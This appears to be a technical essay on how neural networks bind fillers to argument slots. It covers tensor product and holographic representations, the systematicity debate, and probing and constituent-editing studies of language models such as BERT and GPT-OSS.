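Linearly transformed TPRs also cover many ways of binding fillers to slots. A way of binding respects addition if binding the sum of two fillers to a slot gives the sum of the two separate bindings, and likewise for slots. Qiu (2023), in *Tensor Products and Hyperdimensional Computing*, proved that any such way of binding is a linear function of the tensor product. A good fit to a model therefore can't reveal which of these ways the model uses.

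With long enough vectors, the formula can fit even atomic pairs. If each of 80 nouns has its own dimension, and so does each of two slots, then *W* has 160 columns, one for each pair, and each column can be any vector. A fit is therefore evidence of systematic binding only if the filler vectors are too short to allow this, or if the formula also works for pairs left out of the fitting. In the 160-column example, the fitting would not determine the column for a left-out pair.

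### Codes that keep their length

Many researchers adopted Smolensky's idea of binding by multiplication but not his growing grids, which *Vector Symbolic Architectures answer Jackendoff's challenges for cognitive neuroscience* calls "thoroughly impractical". In a vector symbolic architecture, the product of a filler vector and a role vector has the same number of dimensions as each of them.

The best-known version is the holographic reduced representation, which Tony Plate developed in the early 1990s. It uses circular convolution, which, according to *A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2020), amounts to adding the numbers along each diagonal of Smolensky's grid. A diagonal that runs off one edge continues at the opposite one, so a grid of two rows and two columns has two diagonals. For "The lawyer saved the author", their sums are 1 + 1 = 2 and 0 + 1 = 1, so the code is (2,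 1). For the reversed sentence, it is (1, 2).

Two numbers are thus enough to distinguish these sentences, but something has to give. A third sentence, "The lawyer saved the lawyer", shows what:

| Code | The lawyer saved the author | The author saved the lawyer | The lawyer saved the lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of fillers | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Roles added to fillers | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 4, 1 |
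| TPR | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0, 0 |
| Circular convolution | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

With vectors this short, circular convolution can't distinguish a lawyer who saved the author from one who saved themselves. People usually use random vectors with hundreds or thousands of numbers, which makes exact collisions very unlikely, but information is still lost as noise. *Recursive Binding on a Budget* (2026) explains that unbinding one pair from a sum returns the right filler plus a seemingly random remainder from all the other pairs. Choosing the known filler closest to the result works well until there are too many pairs.

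Qiu shows that with *n* perpendicular fillers and *n* perpendicular roles, unbinding all *n*² possible pairs without error takes *n*² numbers, so some loss is unavoidable in a shorter vector. A network doesn't always need that many. A vector of 768 numbers, as in GPT-2 Small, has room for an exact code with 12 slots and filler vectors of 64 numbers. With more slots or longer filler vectors, the network would have to accept some noise or rely on only certain fillers occurring.

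Circular convolution also gives the same result in either order, as *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) notes. A lawyer in the agent slot therefore has the same code as an agent in a "lawyer" slot. This doesn't matter while fillers and roles are separate sets of vectors, but it becomes a problem if one vector can serve as both.

There are many other compressed codes, and the choice among them may not matter much. Hiratani and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Optimal quadratic binding for relational reasoning in vector symbolic neural architectures*, looked for the best rule in a large family that includes circular convolution. They found a very accurate one based on octonions, an eight-dimensional extension of the complex numbers. But when a vector had to hold many pairs, a randomly chosen rule from the same family did just as well. Training would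 therefore be unlikely to favor Plate's rule in particular, and a search for that rule could find nothing in a network that binds well.

### The systematicity debate

Smolensky developed the TPR in response to Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind with neural networks, could not account for the systematicity of thought, by which they meant that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think others with related contents. Evans had made something similar a condition on having thoughts at all, but Fodor and Pylyshyn treated it as a fact about minds that a theory must explain.

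They explained it by supposing that the mind works with symbols that have parts. On this view, which they called Classical, the symbol "Mary" is literally a part of the symbol "John loves Mary", and the same parts can form "Mary loves John". The networks they had in mind consisted of nodes that activate each other. A node labelled "A and B" might activate a node labelled "A", but it would not contain that node, and swapping the labels would not change how the network runs.

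Fodor and Pylyshyn also considered treating each pairing of a filler with its role as an atomic feature. The thought that John loves Mary would then be the set of features John-agent, loves and Mary-patient. But the thought that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally would have the same six features as the thought that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. Adding features such as "agent of loving Mary" would distinguish them, but would require about as many features as there are sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn quote an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has roughly as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

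They thought the only way out was to let the features have parts after all, which would mean adopting the Classical view. *Systematicity redux* presents connectionists with a dilemma. If they can't explain systematicity, their theory is inadequate, and if they explain it by building a symbol system out of a network, they have not offered an alternative to the Classical view.

Smolensky wanted more than a set of features, so he gave TPRs a structure of fillers and roles. But he did not want networks that merely run symbolic rules, which he expected to be as brittle as the rules themselves. In a fully distributed TPR, every unit helps to represent every filler and every role, and a network can process all of them in parallel. Smolensky thought the symbolic description was useful and should be taken seriously, but that the network need not carry out symbolic steps one after another.

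In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991), Fodor and McLaughlin replied that Smolensky's solution doesn't work. They held that a Classical constituent is present whenever the whole is present. For example, nobody can write "The lawyer saved the author" without writing "lawyer". In a network that uses a TPR, the activity of the units in the grid is present, but the vectors for "lawyer" and "agent" may not be anywhere in the network at that moment. They belong to a description of how one could have produced the grid. Vectors that aren't there can't cause anything, so they can't explain why the network treats related sentences in related ways.

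The worked example gives this objection some force. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1) is the lawyer times (1, 0) plus the author times (1, 1). But it is also (the lawyer plus the author) times (1, 0), plus the author times (0, 1). The second analysis uses different role vectors and puts both the lawyer and the author in one slot, and the author again in the other. The matrix is equally consistent with both analyses.

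The philosopher Tim van Gelder, writing in 1990, thought that the dispute rested on too narrow an idea of what it means to have parts. Written sentences have what he called concatenative compositionality, in which the parts appear unchanged in the whole, one next to another. A code has functional compositionality if there are general and reliable procedures for making the whole from the parts and for getting the parts back. For example, if the lawyer is 1 and the author is 3, a sentence can be encoded as 2 to the power of the agent times 3 to the power of the patient. "The lawyer saved the author" is then 2¹ × 3³ = 54, and "The author saved the lawyer" is 2³ × 3¹ = 24. Neither a 1 nor a 3 appears in "54", but factoring it recovers both as exponents.

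The three positions disagree about what would make "lawyer" a real constituent of a sentence's code:

- For Fodor, Pylyshyn and McLaughlin, it must be physically present whenever the code is, and its presence must help to cause what the system does next. The parts need not be side by side in space. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* mentions spoken sentences, whose parts follow each other in time.
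- For van Gelder, it is enough that a general procedure can put "lawyer" in and get it out again. The matrix and the number 54 both qualify.
- For Smolensky, the constituents are the patterns that add up to the whole, even if no group of units ever holds one of them alone.

Van Gelder's condition seems too weak to settle whether a model separates slots from fillers. A mathematician can factor 54, but that doesn't help a network that never carries out a similar operation. Fodor and McLaughlin were right to require that the constituents play a causal role.

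But a cause need not have a place of its own. Suppose the next layer of a network multiplies the matrix by (1, −1), which outputs the lawyer's vector. If we replace the author with a judge, the output stays the same, but if we replace the lawyer with a judge, the output changes to the judge's vector. What happens next therefore depends on the agent and nothing else in the code. This layer also determines which analysis of the four numbers matters, since (1, −1) is an unbinding vector for one set of roles and not for the other. Fodor and McLaughlin could still insist that the whole matrix is the cause, but that looks more like a disagreement about the word "part" than about what the network does. Researchers can test the causal claim by intervening on a real network.

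Fodor and Pylyshyn also wanted to know why thought is always systematic, a demand that is harder to meet because the TPR shows only that a network can be systematic. A network could have clean role vectors for some nouns and no clear structure for the rest. Defenders of networks can reply that a programmer could also write a Classical program that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John". Neither architecture guarantees systematicity without further assumptions, so we have to examine a trained network to find out whether it is systematic. Fodor was not persuaded, and in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997) he argued that Smolensky's solution still didn't work.

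### Nothing unsaturated in a TPR

In a TPR, a filler's unbinding vector returns its role, just as a role's unbinding vector returns its filler. In the worked example, you can read the roles from the rows. The top row of the first sentence is (1, 0), so the lawyer is the agent, and the bottom row is (1, 1), so the author is the patient.

The verb is usually treated as another filler. Zhang and McCoy, for instance, describe each test sentence with three slot-filler pairs, for the subject, the verb and the object. "Saved" then has a vector as complete as the one for "lawyer", and it fills a slot called "verb". The vectors are joined by multiplication and addition, which are operations rather than further vectors in the sum. This agrees with Frege's view that whatever joins the parts of a thought can't be another part of the same kind. But Frege thought the predicate itself was incomplete, and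 here only the operations are. A code closer to his view would represent "saved" as a matrix that acts on the vectors of its arguments.

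## Can argument roles be read from a model's internal states?

The numbers inside a trained model aren't labeled to show which stand for "lawyer" and which for "agent". Researchers studying how models handle roles therefore began with the simpler question of whether a probe can recover the role from a model's vectors.

### Plausible guesses in natural text

In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) introduced a method called edge probing. They ran a sentence through a language model with fixed weights and gave the probe only the vectors for the predicate and one of its arguments. For "Mary pushed John", the probe might get the vectors for "pushed" and "Mary", and the right answer would be that Mary is the pusher. Since the probe gets nothing from the rest of the sentence, any information it uses about the context must already be in those vectors.

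Tenney and colleagues tested four models, including BERT and the first GPT, on semantic roles and seven other tasks. The role labels came from OntoNotes, a large collection of annotated natural text. To measure what context added, they also trained the probe on word vectors from before the model processes any context. Context improved results a lot on syntactic tasks but fairly little on tasks about meaning.

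A probe can often learn to identify argument roles from the words alone. Given "eat" and "strawberry ice cream", anyone can tell what role the ice cream fills without reading the sentence, and natural text is full of such cases. Mahowald and colleagues concluded in 2023 that grammatical cues to which noun is the subject are redundant in most simple clauses across languages. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald summarized their finding about BERT in the title of a 2022 paper, *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order... except when it matters*. Word order matters in a sentence like "The ice cream ate the child", where the words alone suggest the wrong answer. Such sentences are so rare in natural text that a probe can get them wrong and still have a high average score.

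Shortcuts of this kind also affect research on argument structure constructions, which are sentence patterns with their own slots. The ditransitive "She gave him a book", for example, has slots for a giver, a recipient and a thing given. Liu and Wu (2026), in *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, collected 800 sentences from fiction, 200 for each of four constructions, and trained linear probes to tell the constructions apart. Probe accuracy was near chance in BERT's first layer and above 90% from the second layer on, whether the probes used the vector of the subject, the verb or the object. The four groups of sentences were furthest apart in layer 4.

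These scores may depend heavily on single words. One of the constructions, as in "He fought his way to the top", always contains the word "way". Liu and Wu found the others by searching for sequences of word classes, such as a noun followed by an adjective in "She painted the wall red". Even a perfect score would show only that the vectors indicate which slots a sentence has. "She gave him a book" and "He gave her a book" are the same construction with different people in the slots.

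### What a probe can learn by itself

The probe may also have learned the task from its training labels, with little help from the model. Random labels can check for this, but how they are assigned matters. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assigned them by word. In their part-of-speech test, each word in the vocabulary got one of 45 tags at random and kept it wherever it occurred, so "lawyer" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn such tags only by memorizing the tag for each word. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its score on the real task minus its score on the random one.

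| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units memorizes random tags almost as accurately. On the harder task of predicting which word in a sentence another word depends on, a probe of this kind scored 92.3% on the real version and 93.0% on the random version.

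Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. When Hewitt and Liang studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that the probe may have done better on the first layer because words are easier to identify there.

For roles, a similar control would randomly assign each noun a fixed label, either agent or patient. Balanced sentences, like the groups of four that Dawlah and colleagues wrote, are a better check because a probe that has memorized nouns or relies on their position in the sentence will score only 50%. Random labels for words can't reveal reliance on position.

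*Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the control itself. It reports that a method which had looked highly selective in other tests still scored 74% on random tags. The paper suggests that the probe alone may not explain such a score, since the vectors might make some arbitrary labels easy to learn. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the length of the shortest message that would let someone who has the vectors recover the labels. Labels that a probe can learn only by memorizing them need a long message, even if the probe's final accuracy is high.

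Another kind of control compares a trained network with an untrained one. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four small models on Wikipedia text, with 0.4 million to 57 million parameters excluding word vectors. They then gave each model a question and a sentence, such as "Who took a walk?" and "The dog took a long walk in the park", and used a linear probe to mark the answer. They scored the overlap between the marked words and the correct ones from 0 to 100. The frozen models scored between 36 and 45, while the same networks with random weights scored between 24 and 26. Retraining all the weights for the task raised the scores to between 45 and 66. Training on plain text therefore provides some information about roles, but much less than training on roles does.

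Griffiths and Musolesi argue that information about who did what must come from attention between words, because the word vectors are the same in "the dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog". This is true of reversible sentences like these. But in their example about the park, only the dog could have taken a walk, so a probe could find the answer without any representation of those roles.

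### Sentences that differ only in their roles

Denning and colleagues wrote their 94 sentences to avoid this problem. They ran each one, along with four edited versions, through BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 and Persimmon. Llama 2 (seven billion parameters) and Persimmon (eight billion) date from 2023. All four models had learned only to predict words, without later training on human feedback. The researchers took one vector for each sentence, at the full stop or, for BERT, at a marker that opens the input, and computed the cosine similarity between the original and each edited version. This is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

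They also asked 120 people to rate the similarity of such pairs on a scale from 1 to 100. Each person rated only one pair of each type, mixed with unrelated pairs so that the study's purpose would not be obvious. In this table, 1 marks the version most similar to "The lawyer saved the author", and equal ranks mean no significant difference.

| Version | Roles | Rank in all four models | Rank in human ratings |
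|---|---|---|---|
| The author saved the lawyer | Reversed | 1 | 3 |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | Same | 2 | 1 |
| The attorney rescued the writer | Same | 3 | 1 |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | Reversed | 4 | 3 |

For people, the deciding factor was whether the same person did the saving. In the models, shared words had the largest effect, followed by shared syntax and then roles. In every model, the reversed sentence was closer to the original than the passive was, and the results were similar across layers.

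Denning and colleagues concluded that syntax influences the models' representations more than thematic roles do. This seems right if influence means a share of the whole vector, which is what cosine similarity measures. But a feature can take up very little of the vector and still be perfectly readable.

In fact, a flawless TPR would give the same result. Suppose a sentence's code has four slots with perpendicular role vectors, for the agent, the patient, the verb and the voice, and that all vectors have length 1. The voice slot contains either "active" or "passive", which are perpendicular to each other. The original and its passive then agree in three slots out of four, so their cosine similarity is 3/4. The original and its reversal agree in verb and voice, and each of the other two slots contributes *c*, the similarity between the vectors for "lawyer" and "author". Their similarity is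 therefore

(2 + 2*c*)/4

Both nouns are occupations, so *c* might well be 0.9, which gives 0.95. The reversed sentence is closer than the passive whenever *c* is above 0.5, even though unbinding returns the right agent every time. Denning and colleagues rescaled each number in the vectors by its average and spread over a large body of text. This prevents a few large numbers from dominating the result, but two occupations will still resemble each other.

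Similarity is more important in models meant for comparing sentences. In *Compositionality and Sentence Meaning*, Fodor, De Deyne and Suzuki (2024) had people rate the similarity of 2,800 pairs of sentences, chosen to vary word combinations systematically. (James Fodor is not the Jerry Fodor of the systematicity debate.) The transformers they tested, including several trained specifically to produce sentence vectors, matched the ratings poorly. A hybrid that combined word vectors with an explicit parse of each sentence did much better, because it responded to changes in structure as people do. A search with such a transformer for stories about lawyers saving authors might return many stories about authors saving lawyers. But this would still be a problem of how much weight the roles have, and a probe might find them in the same vectors.

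### Same roles or different roles?

Denning and colleagues recognized that a small part of the vector might carry the roles, and looked for it in a second experiment. Their simple sentences were unsuitable because a classifier could have used a trick. If exactly one of two sentences contains "by" and the nouns are in opposite orders, the roles are the same. They therefore wrote 1,200 sentences about someone giving something to someone, in 12 structures, including:

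- The man gave the woman the milk.
- It was the milk that the man gave to the woman.
- The woman was given the milk by the man.

Denning and colleagues used 50 sets of words. For each set, they had two versions of every structure, one with the man as the giver and one with the woman. They call the recipient the patient. For each pair of sentences, they subtracted one sentence's vector from the other's and trained a linear classifier to decide from the difference whether the man and woman had the same roles in both. They trained it on ten structures and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 66 ways of choosing the two test structures. Each round had 9,000 training pairs and 200 test pairs.

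Many of the scores were significantly above chance (0.5), but most were below 0.6. The best came from layer 5 of GPT-2, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.594 to 0.667. Even at that layer, the score ranged from 0.32 to 0.995 depending on which structures were held out, and it was at or below chance in about a third of the rounds.

This looks like strong evidence against a readable role code, but a linear rule is badly suited to the question. Such a rule gives each sentence a score, subtracts one score from the other and compares the result with a threshold. Suppose the model's vectors indicate the agent perfectly, so that the rule can give 1 to every sentence in which the lawyer is the agent and −1 to every sentence in which the author is. For an active and a passive sentence, there are four possible pairs:

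| Agent in the active sentence | Agent in the passive sentence | Roles | Active minus passive | Lawyer's sentence first if roles differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lawyer | lawyer | Same | 0 | 0 |
| author | author | Same | 0 | 0 |
| lawyer | author | Different | 2 | 2 |
| author | lawyer | Different | −2 | 2 |

If one always subtracts the passive from the active, the two pairs with the same roles lie between the two pairs with different roles, so a single threshold can classify at most three of the four correctly.

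No choice of scores gets all four pairs right. Let the two active sentences contribute *a*₁ and *a*₂ to the result, and the two passive ones *p*₁ and *p*₂, where 1 marks the lawyer as agent and 2 the author. The pairs with the same roles get *a*₁ + *p*₁ and *a*₂ + *p*₂, and the pairs with different roles get *a*₁ + *p*₂ and *a*₂ + *p*₁. Both sets of results have the same total, so the first two can't both be above a threshold while the other two are below it, or the other way round. The same is true of a rule that receives the two vectors side by side instead of their difference. If the order of the sentences is random, that rule gets at most three out of four right for either order, so its expected accuracy can't exceed 0.75.

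The last column of the table shows an exception. A linear rule can get every answer right if the lawyer's sentence always comes first when the roles differ, because the order then reveals part of the answer. This could easily happen by accident, for example if someone listed all the sentences with the man as giver, then all those with the woman as giver, and paired each sentence with the ones further down the list.

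Denning and colleagues do not state how they ordered their pairs, but the order can't have been neutral, because a score of 0.995 would then be practically impossible. This makes the low scores hard to interpret. If the order helped with only some of the pairs, the highest possible score may have been well below 1, and 0.6 is better than it looks. If the order helped with all of them, a linear rule could have scored perfectly, and the low scores suggest that the final vectors mark roles differently in different structures. In either case, training and testing used the same 50 sets of words, so even a perfect score would not have shown that the code works for new nouns.

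One simple way to avoid the problem is to multiply the two scores, which gives 1 for both pairs with the same roles and −1 for both pairs with different roles, whatever the order. Another is to give the probe a single sentence and have it identify the agent.

### The attention head that tracked the agent

Denning and colleagues also tested BERT's attention heads, which update each token with a weighted mixture of information from the others. They collected ten of these weights between the verb and the nouns in each sentence and trained the same kind of classifier on them. They could do this only for BERT, because in the other models a word can't draw on later ones.

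Several of the 144 attention heads did well, and the best, in layer 11 of 12, scored 0.79. Unlike the hidden units, it scored about the same whether the two sentences had similar or very different structures. The head put more weight on the agent than on the patient, both from the verb and from the word for the thing given. This held for most of the 12 structures, so the head can't simply have followed word order or grammatical role.

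An average of 0.79 is also above the ceiling for a neutral order, so the exact number deserves some caution. The pattern of weights is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the classifier.

Denning and colleagues describe this as a contrast between attention heads, which capture roles, and hidden units, which mostly don't. But a head computes each attention weight by multiplying vectors derived from the residual stream at two tokens. If the weights in layer 11 distinguish the agent from the patient, the vectors that enter that layer at the verb and the nouns must contain the information to do so. The classifiers for hidden units used only the vector at the opening marker. The experiment therefore seems to have compared information at different tokens, using a rule that multiplies vectors for the heads and one that only adds for the hidden units. It also didn't test whether BERT's predictions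 depend on this head, which would require intervening on it.

Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, looked more directly for the components responsible for roles, using pairs of sentences that differ in a role. They estimated how much each connection in a model contributes to its output, and found that 28 components accounted for 89 to 92% of the total. These circuits developed gradually during training. If so few components account for most of the contribution, it's less surprising that only some of BERT's heads track roles.

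Denning and colleagues compared the head's 0.79 with a human score of 0.703, but the two numbers measure different things. The human score is the share of participants who rated a pair with the same roles as more similar than a pair with opposite roles. In an earlier version of the study, with fewer participants, that share was only 56.9%. The other students in that version could probably tell who gave the milk to whom, but may have thought that the wording mattered more.

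### Asking which noun fills the slot

Results are much better when researchers test one sentence at a time. Zhang and McCoy took a single vector for each sentence from three recent models and trained linear probes to identify the subject, the verb and the object. The subject and object probes each chose among 77 nouns, so random guessing would be right about 1.3% of the time. All the probes were close to perfect except the one for the object in ModernBERT, an updated version of BERT.

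A bag of concepts can't explain this result, because it would only narrow the choice to the two nouns in the sentence, and a probe guessing between them would be right about half the time. Model size alone doesn't explain the difference from the results of Denning and colleagues either, since the largest of the three models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, is about as big as Persimmon. Its training to produce sentence vectors may matter, but what the probe had to predict is at least as likely an explanation.

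In simple active sentences, a probe could still identify the subject and object by position alone. Dawlah and colleagues tested linear probes on balanced sentences with familiar noun pairs, in models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. The probes scored 97.5 to 98.9%, which position can't explain.

Neither result distinguishes systematic binding from atomic pairs. With 77 nouns and five verbs, there are only 29,645 combinations of subject, verb and object, and Zhang and McCoy trained their probes on 23,717 sentences. That is enough for each noun to appear about 300 times in each role, so the probes could have learned each of the 154 atomic pairs separately.

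## Can a model's vectors be rebuilt and edited slot by slot?

A probe for the subject uses only the part of a vector that helps it identify the subject noun. In a more demanding test, researchers list a sentence's slots and fillers, predict the whole vector from that list, and check whether the model works as well with the predicted vector as with its own. McCoy and colleagues do this with a method called DISCOVER, which predicts the vector using a tensor product representation (TPR).

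### Replacing an encoder with a formula

The method is easiest to follow on one of the small trained networks, which reads a list of up to six letters, such as Q M Z C, and writes it backwards. It is a recurrent network, an older type that reads one item at a time and updates a single vector after each. Its encoder turns the list into a vector of 64 numbers. Its decoder writes the answer from that vector alone, so the vector must contain both the letters and their order.

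DISCOVER has four steps:

1. Choose the fillers, here the letters, and a role scheme, which is a rule that assigns each filler a role.
2. Fit a linearly transformed TPR to the encoder's vectors. Training adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors and the linear transformation until the results are as close to the encoder's vectors as possible.
3. Take lists that played no part in the fitting, compute their vectors with the fitted formula, and give these to the decoder in place of the encoder's.
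4. Count how often the decoder still writes the whole answer correctly.

McCoy and colleagues compared five role schemes:

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C | Roles in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 6 |
| Right to left | 4th from end | 3rd from end | 2nd from end | last | 6 |
| Bidirectional | 1st and 4th from end | 2nd and 3rd from end | 3rd and 2nd from end | 4th and last | 21 |
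| Neighbours | between start and M | between Q and Z | between M and C | between Z and end | 729 |
| Bag of words | present | present | present | present | 1 |

With bidirectional roles, the decoder wrote at least 99.98% of the lists correctly for each of the ten trained copies of the network. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, while left-to-right roles and the bag of words did badly. This makes sense for a network that has to begin with the last letter. In networks trained to copy the list, left-to-right roles generally did better than right-to-left ones. In networks trained to put the letters in alphabetical order, where the original order is irrelevant, even the bag of words did fairly well.

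The poor scores matter because they show that the formula can fail. With left-to-right roles, any TPR must satisfy

*v*(Q M Z) − *v*(Q S) + *v*(V S) = *v*(V M Z)

where *v* is the vector for a list. Changing the first letter from Q to V always has to change the vector by the same amount, whatever comes after it. Nothing forces a trained network to obey such a rule. Extra roles don't guarantee success either, since the 729 neighbour roles did worse than the 21 bidirectional ones for every network and task that depended on order.

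The decoder's answers are a better test of a fit than how close the fitted vectors are to the originals. Zhang and McCoy fitted TPRs to recurrent networks that reverse lists of six numbers. For the simplest network, the fit accounted for only 83% of the variation in the vectors, but the decoder made no mistakes when given the fitted vectors, so the missing 17% can't have been important for the task. In a more elaborate network, a linear probe identified the first number only 59% of the time, yet the decoder correctly reversed over 99.9% of the lists from fitted vectors. A failed linear probe therefore doesn't show that the information is missing, or that the code lacks the structure of a TPR.

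McCoy, Linzen, Dunbar and Smolensky first used DISCOVER in 2019, on recurrent networks and on models that produce sentence vectors. In 2020, Soulos and colleagues showed that a fitted TPR could also guide edits to a recurrent network's vectors, and developed a version that learns its own roles. In the 2026 study, McCoy and colleagues applied the method to large language models.

### What the vector at the full stop contains

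A typical language model has no encoder that compresses a sentence into one vector, so McCoy and colleagues used the vector at the full stop. They took it from seven models, ranging from GPT-2 XL to Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. For each of five layers in each model, they trained a new, small transformer as a decoder to write out the sentence from that vector.

For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", these decoders were right every time, even after the researchers replaced the models' vectors with a TPR that had just three roles (subject, verb and object). The test sentences were new to both the decoders and the TPRs. So in all seven models, a sum of three parts is enough to preserve who helped whom.

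In these sentences, however, the subject is always the second word. To separate position from grammatical role, McCoy and colleagues generated more varied sentences, with passives, relative clauses, and pairs of clauses joined by words such as "and" or "after". One was "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer." They then compared bidirectional roles, which depend only on word order, with syntactic roles, which describe a word's path to the main verb. The syntactic role of "sailor", for instance, would be subject of a verb in an "after" clause. Bidirectional roles did much better in every model.

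The decoders might have favored word order because they were trained to write the words in order. McCoy and colleagues tested this by training new decoders to write the sentence's grammatical structure instead, as a bracketed tree or as a list of which word depends on which. Bidirectional roles still did best. They concluded that the vector at the full stop records mainly the sequence of words.

This weakens the perfect score on simple sentences as evidence about argument slots. "Second from the left and fourth from the right" is a slot for a word in a string, defined without reference to the verb. The lawyer is in that slot in "The lawyer saved the author" but comes last in "The author was saved by the lawyer", even though the lawyer does the saving in both. A code made of such slots distinguishes a sentence from its reversal and contains everything needed to work out who saved whom, but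 some other part of the model would still have to work it out.

Word-order roles may also help explain why Denning and colleagues found that models' vectors for a sentence and its passive were further apart than those for a sentence and its reversal. The reversal only swaps two nouns and leaves the other words in place. The passive adds two words, so no word keeps its bidirectional role.

Oddly, in the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the decoder did better with the fitted vectors than with the model's own, correctly writing out 96% of the varied sentences rather than 71%. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the model's vectors follow the TPR only roughly, and that the formula gives the decoder a clean version of the same code. They see this as support for Smolensky's view that neural networks approximate symbol systems without ever exactly becoming them.

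That seems plausible, but the gain is also a reason to treat these scores carefully. The formula starts from the correct words in the correct places, so the vector it produces can clearly encode information that may be only faint in the model's own vector for that sentence. A score of 96% therefore describes a pattern across many sentences, and a particular vector may lack some of the information that pattern predicts.

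### Replacing almost everything GPT-OSS computes from its input

The decoders in that experiment were new networks, so their success doesn't show that the language models themselves use the same code. McCoy and colleagues next worked with GPT-OSS alone and let it write its own answers. They gave it six tasks:

| Task | Example of what GPT-OSS had to do |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Work out 7 + −6 × 3 |
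| Syllogisms | Pick the conclusion that follows from two premises |
| Code | Give the result of a short Python program |
| Passives | Turn an active sentence into a passive one |
| Tense | Put a past-tense sentence into the present |
| Questions | Turn a statement into a yes/no question |

Each prompt began with instructions and at least one solved example, which the researchers left unchanged. In the rest of the prompt, they replaced every token's vector at each of 25 layers with one computed from a fitted formula, and GPT-OSS had to answer using these replacements. This took more than 3,000 hours of computing on advanced chips, so they used only one model.

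The best role scheme was specific to each task. For the language tasks, it used roles such as "subject noun" and "adjective modifying the object". It also assumed that each token's vector contains all the words so far, and that a word's role depends partly on the type of word whose vector stores it. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "helped" contains "spy" in the role of subject noun as stored at a verb, and the vector at "poet" contains it in the role of subject noun as stored at an object noun.

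With this scheme, GPT-OSS's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on every task, with the largest drop in arithmetic. Schemes in which each token's vector contains only that token did worse, so the vectors seem to combine several fillers and slots.

A hand-written parser assigned these roles, but its labels can't account for the whole result. They help only to the extent that GPT-OSS's own vectors differ depending on whether a noun is the subject or the object. If the vectors were the same in both cases, the fitting would give both roles the same vector, and the labels would make no difference.

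Syntactic roles did better than word order here, unlike in the experiment with full stops. But they did only slightly better on the three language tasks, and the syntactic scheme for passives had 1,130 roles against 993 for word order, which gave it more freedom to fit. These tasks also can't separate subject from agent, because every input sentence was active and whoever did the action was therefore also the subject.

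### Editing one filler or one slot

Since a TPR is a sum, researchers can change one part and leave the others alone. Write *c*(lawyer, subject) for what the lawyer contributes to the vector as subject. To replace the lawyer with a judge, they compute

*v* − *c*(lawyer, subject) + *c*(judge, subject)

Here *v* is the model's own vector, and only the two contributions come from the fitted TPR. Soulos and colleagues called this constituent surgery. Unlike activation patching, it calculates the change from a formula, so it doesn't need a second run of the model. The change usually affects every number in the vector, because no single number represents the lawyer.

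An edit succeeds if the model answers as though it had received the edited input. McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, with 100 examples of each, and the average success rate was 90.3%. Some of them replaced a filler, and others moved one to a different slot:

| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Replace a letter in a Python list | 99% |
| Change which function the program calls | 95% |
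| Replace a number in a sum | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers in a sum | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |

For example, GPT-OSS was asked to put "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into the present tense. After the edit to the vector for "polite", it should answer "The polite economists stop the tourists." In GPT-2, such an edit could simply change the position vectors, but GPT-OSS has none, so the edits must have changed something the model learned to represent.

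The edits to relative clauses are more informative about argument slots than the adjective edits, which change who was polite but not who stopped whom. In "The economists stopped the tourist who advised the poet", the tourist did the advising. Moving the clause to the subject makes the economists the advisers, so the right answer, in the present tense, is "The economists who advise the poet stop the tourist", with "advise" instead of "advises". The past-tense input doesn't show which form is needed, because "advised" is the same for singular and plural subjects. GPT-OSS has to connect the verb with its new subject, and it succeeded in nearly 96% of cases.

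The average was 90% rather than 100%, which McCoy and colleagues take as further evidence that the model is only approximately symbolic. This is weak evidence, because an imperfect fit would also make some edits fail, and GPT-OSS makes mistakes even without editing, particularly on syllogisms, where it is right only 76% of the time.

### Where the model stores the slot

To change "spy" to "astronaut" in "The spy helped the poet", McCoy and colleagues edited the vectors at "spy" and every later token, in all layers, because they assumed that the later vectors also encode information about the spy. They then repeated the experiments, editing only the vectors at the word being replaced.

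For most fillers, this local edit worked almost as well as the full one, but the success rate fell substantially when the edit moved a filler to another slot. GPT-OSS thus seems to store most of the information about a word's identity at the word itself, but to spread information about its slot over many tokens.

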